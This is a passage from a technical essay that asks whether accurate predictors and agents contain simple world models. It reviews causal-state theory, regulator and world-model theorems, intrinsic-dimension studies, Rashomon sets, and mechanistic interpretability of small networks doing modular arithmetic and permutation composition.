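The proof compares the ε-machine with any other model whose internal state depends only on the history. It measures uncertainty by entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the outcome. A model is maximally predictive if, for every L, its internal state leaves no more uncertainty about the next L symbols than the whole history does.

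Suppose one internal state of such a model covers histories from two causal states, A and B. The best forecast from that internal state is then an average of the forecasts for A and B. Those two forecasts differ for some L, because otherwise A and B would be the same causal state. An average of two different distributions has more entropy than the two have on average, so the model is less certain about those L symbols than it could be, which contradicts the assumption. Each internal state therefore falls within one causal state, apart from histories with zero probability, so the internal state determines the causal state.

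This is reading 3, and it holds for perfect predictors regardless of their architecture or training. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that no equally predictive set of states takes fewer bits to record, and that any equally predictive set that takes the same number of bits is the same set with different labels.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a causal state is little more than a forecast, and a model that always forecasts correctly must have the means to do so. In the example, the causal state is the last symbol. Anyone can read that from the input, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count it as something a network had learned.

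A predictor has to do more when the source emits the results of two coin tosses, then a 1 if they differed or a 0 if they matched, and repeats. After the second toss, a perfect predictor must encode whether the two results differed, which no weighted sum of them can give. If a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers does give it, the network has computed something that was not explicit in the input.

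But the theorem does not guarantee this. A model that stored the whole history would also be maximally predictive, since the history determines the causal state. There is always a function from the internal state to the causal state, but it may be as complicated as the original prediction problem.

### Perfect predictors that are not simple

The theorem sets a minimum on what a perfect predictor stores, but not the maximum needed to show that the predictor is simple. The minimum can even be infinite. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that the causal states may be finite in number, countably infinite or a continuum.

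A very simple machine can have infinitely many. Suppose that it has two hidden positions, A and B. In A it emits a 1 and then stays or moves to B, with equal probability. In B it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and returns to A, also with equal probability. An observer sees only the symbols. A 0 means that the machine is back in A, and every further 1 makes B more likely. After n 1s in a row, the probability of B is n/(n+1), so the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is

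n / (2(n+1)),

which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. These are all different, so a perfect predictor has to count the 1s without limit. (Researchers have found probabilities of this kind, for the hidden positions of a source, in the representations of small trained networks.)

The simplest account of how the symbols arise has two positions, but the smallest set of states that predicts them perfectly is infinite. A scientist would want the two positions, but the theorem does not imply that a perfect predictor has them as separate parts. *Tools for network dynamics* raises a related practical problem: large systems with irregular connections may have very many causal states.

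Even when the number of causal states is finite, a network need not store them compactly. Ten independent copies of the first source have 2^10 = 1,024 joint causal states. A network could track these with ten on-off units, one for each source, or with 1,024 unrelated patterns of activity, one for each combination. Both would satisfy the theorem, but only the ten-unit version contains the ten-part description that a scientist would hope to extract. The theorem also does not settle reading 4, since a network might store the causal state in one place and still compute its forecast from a stored copy of the history.

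### Predicting one step ahead, and almost perfectly

Engineers usually train language models to predict only the next token, and a model may not need the full causal state for that. After the first toss of the two-coin source, there are two causal states because the result affects the third symbol. But the next symbol is a fair toss either way, so merging the two states doesn't make the forecast of that symbol any worse. The source has five causal states in all but only three different next-symbol forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that causal states are the simplest choice for predicting futures of every length, but that a coarser set can be just as good for short futures.

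How much this matters depends on the network's design. A recurrent network carries forward only its internal state. If that state omits the result of the first coin, the network will fail at the third symbol, so perfect next-symbol forecasts at every step require it to encode the full causal state. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can look up the first coin when predicting the third symbol and doesn't have to use it before then.

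Real predictors also make small errors, and small errors can hide large differences. Imagine two equally common diseases, with survival rates of 50% and 52%. A model that cannot tell them apart predicts 51% for every patient. If H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, the cost is

H(0.51) − ½[H(0.50) + H(0.52)] ≈ 0.0003 bits per patient.

By comparison, a model of the first source that merged its two states and always gave 1 a probability of one-third would lose about 0.25 bits per symbol, more than 800 times as much. The loss grows with the square of the gap between the two probabilities. Distinguishing the model that merges the diseases from the perfect one with reasonable confidence would take test data on roughly 40,000 patients. Yet the diseases might have entirely different causes, and a researcher who examined the merged model would find no distinction between them.

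A predictor can also be simpler if small errors are allowed. For the two-position machine, a predictor that stops counting at five 1s needs only six states and loses about 0.00005 bits per symbol. This fits the phrase "at least approximately" in the 2021 claim, but it shows only that a simple model could predict almost as well, which is reading 2. Once forecasts may be slightly wrong, the proof no longer guarantees that every causal state can be recovered from the model.

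### Predicting a single outcome

Many scientific models predict one outcome from one input, such as a crop yield from a season's weather, rather than a stream of symbols. The same proof applies if we assign two inputs to the same state whenever they give the same distribution over the outcome, but its conclusion is weaker.

A 2 by 6 rectangle and a 3 by 4 rectangle both have an area of 12, so they share a state. A perfect predictor of area must encode the area, since that is its output, but the theorem doesn't imply that it multiplies. The gas in the 2021 paper is a harder case for the claim, because doubling both the temperature and the volume leaves the pressure unchanged. A model that perfectly predicts pressure from the particles' paths must therefore encode the pressure but need not encode the temperature. It would need the temperature if it also had to predict which way heat would flow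 between this gas and another. Perfect accuracy on one question guarantees only that the model encodes the answer to that question, so a theorem with a more interesting conclusion has to require more of the model.

### Regulators

Some of these stronger demands come from research on systems that act. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about regulators, which keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. An event S in the system and the regulator's response R together determine the outcome Z. The paper defines regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible.

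Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. If it sometimes gave two responses to an event that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes, Z, by more often choosing the response whose outcome is more common. If both responses led to the same outcome, it could drop one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a table with one response for each event. Conant and Ashby called this table a model of the system, and inferred that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

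But the table may have the same entry in every row. If closing a greenhouse's vents keeps its temperature steady in any weather, an optimal regulator can leave them closed and encode nothing about the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay by John Wentworth, argues that the original paper's title and summary are badly misleading if "making a model" has its ordinary meaning. *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and develops a different version of the theorem.

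Conant and Ashby also conceded that regulators that are not models might work equally well, though they considered them unnecessarily complex. This matters for neural networks because ordinary training does not guarantee the simplest network that can do the task.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover much more than a table of responses, because they assume much more. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states. It can observe every state and get from any one to any other, and each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. A user gives it a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone determine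 every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door 100 times, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. The robot can bet that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times, and its actions reveal which bet it chose. The second bet is better when r is small, and an optimal robot switches to the first at r = 30. A tester can therefore work out how often the door opens by trying different values of r.

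With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, goals of 101 steps guarantee an error below 0.08, but guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take goals of more than 5,500 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so an agent can meet the assumptions without having learned how rare the event is.

The result also depends on goals that extend over time. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned any transition probability. They construct one that chooses optimally whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

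Researchers tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had mastered. This suggests that the method can work even when the theorem's assumptions fail, but the environment was very small.

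*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks, and replaces the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition. Under this version, a robot that handled doors reliably but usually failed on stairs would reveal a lot about doors and much less about stairs.

Little of this applies to pure prediction. In a fully observed environment, the recovered model is a table of next-state probabilities, which a perfect next-state predictor already outputs. The theorem also recovers the table from the agent's choices across many goals, and for any one goal the agent needs only to make the right choice. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

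### Predictors that survive changes in the world

An earlier theorem does cover prediction. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the goal fixed and change the world instead. They consider decisions that do not affect the environment, which include classification and regression. (According to its title, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that do.)

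The predictor must perform nearly optimally after any local change to the variables that generate the data, such as fixing one at a set value or adding a constant to it. These changes can affect variables the predictor cannot observe, and they include random mixtures of changes. The tester tells the predictor what has changed, which makes the task easier than ordinary extrapolation.

For almost all tasks, an optimal predictor's responses then determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect its score. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and never its average. If the predictor falls short of optimal by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

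As a simplified example, suppose that switching on a certain gene makes a cell malignant with probability p = 0.8. An experimenter makes the cell healthy with probability q and otherwise switches on the gene. The predictor knows q and has to guess whether the cell is malignant. The probability of malignancy is 0.8(1 − q), so the best guess changes from "malignant" to "healthy" at q = 0.375. An outsider who doesn't know p but sees the guess change there can solve p(1 − 0.375) = 0.5 to get p = 0.8, and so learn the strength of a causal effect from the predictor's yes-or-no guesses.

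Held-out accuracy does not test this ability. Richens and Everitt point out that data from a single source generally cannot show whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. A predictor can therefore be perfect on new data from that source without encoding the direction. The theorem supports the 2021 paper's hedge about extrapolation, but it requires a predictor to do well under every possible change to every variable. A maize model trained in Iowa that does well in Kenya has done so under only one combination of changes. Richens and Everitt expect that doing well under fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.

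They conclude that one can always extract an interpretable causal model from a system that is capable and robust enough. That model can be large. If 700 genes affect the outcome, it will include all 700. The method also requires the experimenter to know the variables in advance. A biologist has to know that a gene exists before switching it on, and a physicist without the concept of temperature could not use the method to discover it.

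## How simple trained networks turn out to be when measured

Researchers can also measure a trained network without knowing the relevant variables in advance. For example, they can estimate how many ways its internal states vary, or how many adjustable numbers its training needs. These estimates are usually far smaller than the network's size, so they can seem to support the 2021 claim.

### Counting dimensions layer by layer

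In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured 14 networks that classify photographs. They fed images to each network and treated the numbers that a layer produced for each image as the coordinates of a point. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of the cloud of points with a version of Levina and Bickel's method that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a curve, but only about 3.5% further in 20 dimensions.

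The estimated dimension rose in the early layers, to between 100 and 120 in most of the networks, and then fell. In the last hidden layer it was between 12 and 25, although those layers had 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on new images, and the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94. In a network with random weights, the dimension stayed about the same across layers, so training produced the rise and fall. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, the dimension grew towards the output.

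This fits the idea that accurate networks find something simple, but the low dimension near the output may reflect the labels more than the photographs. The networks had to distinguish about 1,000 categories, which requires ten on-off units, so one would expect a dimension of around ten near the output, as Ansuini and colleagues point out.

Language models don't choose from such a short list of answers, but their estimated dimensions are also low. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found dimensions in the tens when five models with 4,096 units per layer were given 20-token passages. The estimates peaked in the early to middle layers of most models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of 19 to 22 in six smaller models, whose layers had between 768 and 2,048 units. *Geometry of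 Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions from 5 to 38, and Llama models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate.

In the middle layers, however, Cheng and colleagues found that the estimated dimension grew during training and was lower for passages with their words in random order. Random word order has no short description, so if the estimates measured how complicated the text is, they should have been higher for those passages. It seems more likely that a trained model distinguishes passages in more ways when the passages mean something. Whether a low estimate is a good sign therefore depends on the kind of network and the layer.

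### What the estimates track

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these figures do not measure dimension. Almost every common type of layer is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it stretches the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a function cannot spread a curve out into a surface, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise. In a language model the true dimension is zero at every layer, because the set of possible finite texts is countable and a countable set has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates instead closely follow an entropy measure of how evenly a layer's variation is spread over different directions.

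One can fairly reply that the true dimension concerns infinitely small distances, which rarely matter in science. A strip of paper a kilometre long and a centimetre wide is, for most purposes, a line. But the measured dimension then depends on which differences happen to be large. When Ansuini and colleagues added a random overall brightness to each picture of a digit, the pictures varied in one more way, but the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3 because the differences in brightness were much larger than the others. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the extreme case, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor reduces the measured dimension to one. A network that removes irrelevant brightness will therefore appear to raise the dimension, even though it has made the problem simpler.

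The estimates also depend on the choice of examples. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares nouns with prepositions in an eight-billion-parameter model. Nouns had the higher dimension in an ordinary sample, which contained more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. In a sample of 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The result depends on the sample because a model's states for one word in different contexts form a cluster. If each word occurs m times and the method looks at the k nearest neighbours, it measures how one word varies with context when k is below m, and how words differ from one another when k is well above m. With 10,000 samples and k = 128, the change begins when the sample contains about 78 different words.

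It is still safe to conclude that the internal states vary in far fewer ways than the number of units would allow. This is a form of simple structure, so it is relevant to reading 1, but it does not guarantee a short formula. A mountain road is one-dimensional, yet a map has to record every bend, and a 15-dimensional representation could bend as irregularly in all 15 dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues found that the representations are strongly curved. In one network, it took about 200 straight axes to capture 90% of the variation in a representation with an estimated dimension of 18. None of these studies provides coordinates for the curved surface, which reading 3 would require, and a count of dimensions cannot show that the network uses them.

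### Scientific models that resemble one another

If models with very different designs learn the same representation, that representation may reflect what they model more than how they were designed. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some took molecules as input in the form of text strings, some took them as atoms in three-dimensional space, and some took protein sequences or structures. The researchers mainly tested whether structures that were close neighbours in one model's last hidden layer were also neighbours in another's.

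The models' internal representations were often similar, even when one model read text and the other read atomic positions. Materials models that predicted energies more accurately also had representations more similar to the best model's. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the representations fell in a narrow band for each dataset, at about 5 for small molecules near equilibrium and about 10 for two more varied collections. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

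Their other results make this less certain. On familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset resembled one another more than models with the same architecture did, so some of the similarity comes from shared data. The materials models also learned from energies computed with density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, and may share its errors. On large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode truly universal structure.

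MACE-OFF, a model of organic molecules, was an exception in the other direction. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but did not much resemble the other accurate models, so high accuracy on this dataset did not require the common representation. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that MACE-OFF's representation would transfer badly, and one of the other accurate models does outperform it on a broader set of molecules.

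Convergence would be good evidence of structure in matter itself if it held between models with independent data and independently measured targets. It would also be a reason to look for the same variables in every model. But comparing neighbours cannot identify those variables. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an electronic one will rank a hundred rooms in the same order, although neither contains a theory of heat.

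### Training along a few random directions

Simplicity might also lie in the parameters. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers training needs to adjust. They took a network with D parameters, set them to random values θ₀, and allowed training to move them only along d random directions:

θ = θ₀ + P·z.

Here P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z contains the d numbers that training adjusts. They increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

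The first test was a toy problem with 1,000 parameters, in which the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. This imposes only ten conditions, so one can move in 990 independent directions from any solution and still have a solution. As expected, training restricted to d random directions first succeeded at d = 10. For a network with 199,210 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, the required d was about 750. Across 20 networks of different shapes, the number of parameters varied 24-fold, but the required d varied only by a factor of 1.33. The extra parameters mostly added more ways of reaching the same performance.

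Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 adjustable numbers to reach the 90% mark at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Longer pretraining lowered this count, and it was generally lower for larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the count as the length of the task's description, given the pretrained model. The description is short because the fixed part of the model is very large, as with the compression bounds for add-ons.

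The 90% mark is also lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the mark is 81%, and a program that always answers "yes" is already right about 67% of the time, because about two-thirds of the sentence pairs in that dataset are paraphrases. Li and colleagues report that completely matching a very well-tuned network can take nearly as many directions as the network has parameters. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the measured d also depends on the training procedure, and that networks with most of their weights deleted often do as well with fewer adjustable numbers.

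The toy problem shows why a small d need not correspond to meaningful parts. Each of the ten adjustable numbers moves all 1,000 parameters, and therefore all ten sums. Someone who already knew about the sums could compute them from the ten numbers, but no one could discover them by examining any single number. A different random matrix would give ten different numbers that work equally well. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) provides a scientific case, in which networks are trained to satisfy a known physical equation. In one example, adjusting ten numbers, one for each of ten random directions, was enough to match the loss of the full network. This bears on reading 2, because the ten numbers were enough even though they are not terms in the equation.

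### The spectrum of the weights

The 2021 paper's view that modern networks have intermediate-scale structure rests on work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, one of its own authors. They studied the weight matrix W by which each layer multiplies its input. The eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer amplifies signals in different directions. If W has N rows, M columns (no more than N) and independent random entries of variance σ², then nearly all the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N lie between

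σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

For a random matrix with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this band runs from 0.25σ² to 2.25σ². Martin and Mahoney found a band of this kind in small, older networks, with a few larger eigenvalues above it. An analyst could keep those few and discard the rest as noise. They found no clear edge in large modern networks, where the density of eigenvalues fell off roughly as λ^(−α), with α mostly between 2 and 4. If α is 3 and 400 eigenvalues exceed some value, about 100 will exceed twice that value and about 25 will exceed four times it. The decline is so gradual that there is no natural point at which to stop counting components.

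If this is right, we are less likely to find a short list of parts inside a modern network, although the network may still compute a simple function. The exponents have been useful in practice. In 2021 Martin, Tongsu Peng and Mahoney used them to predict, without any test data, which networks in a related group would be more accurate. In 2024 a group that included Mahoney used them to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of a language model.

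The interpretation is more doubtful. Matthias Thamm, Max Staats and Bernd Rosenow reported in 2022 that most of the spectrum in the trained networks they examined matches that of a random matrix, and that the largest values do not generally follow a power law. This looks more like the older picture of a few informative directions and a lot of noise. In 2024 Vignesh Kothapalli and colleagues produced heavy-tailed spectra in two-layer networks by training them with large steps on a very simple target, which depended on a single weighted sum of the inputs. Heavy tails in the weights can therefore come from the training procedure, so they do not establish that the subject has complicated structure at every scale.

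### Many equally accurate models

One argument for simplicity doesn't require measuring the trained network. The Rashomon set consists of all the models in some class whose error is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film about conflicting witnesses. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr argue in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) that if this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

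In the basic version of the argument, a fraction r of all the models in a large class is accurate, and the class contains k simple models that are scattered through it at random. The probability that at least one simple model is accurate is then

1 − (1 − r)^k.

If one model in 1,000 is accurate and there are 5,000 simple models, the chance that at least one simple model is accurate is over 99%. This assumes the simple models are a random sample, which they are not, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version in which every complicated model has a simple one close to it. Measuring the fraction of accurate models directly is usually impractical. As a rough check, they suggest seeing whether several very different learning methods reach about the same accuracy.

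Rudin and other colleagues had already found that a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that may use more than 130 pieces of information. This strongly supports reading 2 for that dataset. But it gives no reason to think that COMPAS contains the three rules, which the researchers found by searching the data without examining COMPAS itself.

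The argument is also weaker where predictions are most accurate. In 2023 Semenova, Harry Chen, Parr and Rudin showed that noisier data tend to produce larger Rashomon sets, because noise makes it harder to tell good models from slightly worse ones. Rearrest is hard to predict, so many models do about equally well. The 2021 claim is about models that predict well, for which the set may be small. A small set can still contain a simple model, but its size gives no reason to expect one. For example, astronomers measure the planets' positions so precisely that few models fit them, and Newton's simple model is one of those few.

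## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work backwards from a network's weights to the algorithm it follows. Their clearest successes are with small networks trained on problems that have exact answers. In these networks, they can check both whether a simple model's variables are present (reading 3) and whether the network uses them (reading 4).

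### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

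A nearest-neighbour method would get every new pair wrong, because the training examples closest to a new pair share one of its numbers, and changing only the other number always changes the sum. A network that answers new pairs correctly must therefore have learned some of the structure of addition.

This network learned the algorithm late. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported such delayed jumps in 2022, called them grokking.

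Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method, which treats numbers as rotations:

1. Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

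We can do this by hand for 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and k = 1, so that each step round the circle is 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for its sine, which is the point at 102.9°, or two steps round. The scores are then:

| Answer c | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 |
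| 0 and 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 |

The highest score goes to 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the runner-up, which scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap because each frequency has different runners-up. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

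Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on these five frequencies. They split its output scores into waves of every frequency and deleted some. Deleting any one of the five made the network much worse, whereas deleting everything else reduced its loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the five cosines and five sines. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for giving all 113 answers equal probability. This is strong evidence for reading 4, since the network fails without the proposed variables and works slightly better when only they are kept.

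The researchers repeated the deletions on copies of the network saved during training to find when the method appeared. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network did not need the key frequencies to answer its training pairs, so it was memorizing those pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, it came to depend on the frequencies, but its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorized answers faded. They attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorization. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never learned to handle new pairs.

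Perfect accuracy on the training data was therefore not evidence of a simple model, but high held-out accuracy did go with one. The network had largely formed the compact method before it did well on new pairs, so low held-out accuracy did not mean the method was absent. The method fits the phrase "some sort of parsimonious model", but it is not the obvious rule of adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is too large, so someone who looked only for that rule would have missed it.

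*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies equally, so there was no short list to extract. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the wrong choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Every nonzero number is therefore a power of 3, and we can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If we list the numbers in order of their exponents, the network's representation again contains only a few frequencies. The network had reduced multiplication to addition, which is hard to see when the numbers are in their usual order.

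The rotation method also appears outside networks that handle symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator, specifically a diffusion model, that added numbers given as pictures. The analysis covers the easiest case, in which the same picture always represents a given number.

### Clocks, pizzas and other methods

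In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on addition modulo 59 and found that small changes in design led to different algorithms. The rotation method, which they call the clock, requires multiplying quantities such as cos(wa) and cos(wb). A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each input gets.

When the researchers fixed the attention weights so that the network could not multiply in this way, it still placed the numbers on circles but used another method, the pizza. It averages the points for a and b and finds which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. Its score for an answer c is

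|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. With one circle it got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%.

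When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, even though the network wasn't using the clock. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

Networks with stronger attention tended to use the clock method, while those with wider layers tended to use the pizza method. Both methods compute the angle of a + b, so they arguably share a simple model and differ only in how they calculate it. But most of the networks did not clearly use either method. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers in lines or more tangled curves and still reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, but Zhong and colleagues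 did not analyse these arrangements in detail.

The number of frequencies a network uses also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found three to eight frequencies in transformers but about half the modulus in simple networks without attention. For a modulus of 113, that would be about 56 frequencies, with the same short rule repeated for each.

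### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers also disagree about what one kind of network does. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects and has to give the permutation that results from doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Addition on a circle is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. With the four-dimensional matrices that the networks learned most often, an answer's score is the number of objects it puts in the correct place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and no other can score more than 2, because two different permutations disagree about at least two objects. Chughtai and colleagues recovered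 these matrices from the hidden units, and replacing the relevant activity with the exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%. However, networks trained from different random starting points often learned different sets of matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found that a typical unit responds to where each permutation sends a single object. Its two inputs cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts, say, object 1 in place 5. Five objects and five places give 25 such facts, which together determine the permutation. Adding them up amounts to counting the objects in the correct place, so this account predicts much the same scores as the matrix account. But Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network computes those scores by multiplying matrices, as the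 matrix account claims, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number.

They tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. Swapping the internal codes for the first and second permutation reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 1%, as they expected. A standard unit outputs zero for any negative input, which makes inputs that cancel harder to distinguish from inputs that don't. When they replaced this rule with the absolute value, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

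### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Both teams had fitted their explanations to the weights and supported them with interventions, so choosing between them required a further test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using an explanation to prove that a network is accurate. Running the network on every input always proves this without any understanding of the network, but it takes a long time. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, for example by showing that thousands of inputs behave alike. Wherever the explanation leaves part of the network uncovered, the proof has to assume the worst case. An explanation scores well if the proof is short and the accuracy it guarantees is close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity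 of an explanation.

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The method is easy to describe. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copies whatever gets the most attention. The results below are averages over all 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
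|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third uses more of what the researchers understood but guarantees a much lower accuracy, because the worst-case effects of small irregularities in the weights add up. In practice these irregularities hardly affect the network, whose true accuracy is 99.9%. The short description captures what the network does but leaves out many details needed for a proof.

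Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this test to the dispute about permutations. They first found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, much as turning a cube rearranges its corners. Both earlier teams had missed this structure. For the most common matrices, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors, which is enough to give it the properties that both teams had observed.

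The new account also explains why networks in the first study learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another of the same size. The more common kind needs 5 vectors and so at least 25 units, while the other needs 10 vectors and at least 100 units.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, their explanation yielded a proof of at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. For roughly half, it yielded no guarantee, and many of those networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. The explanation by Stander and colleagues yielded no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that this is only weak evidence against Stander's explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.
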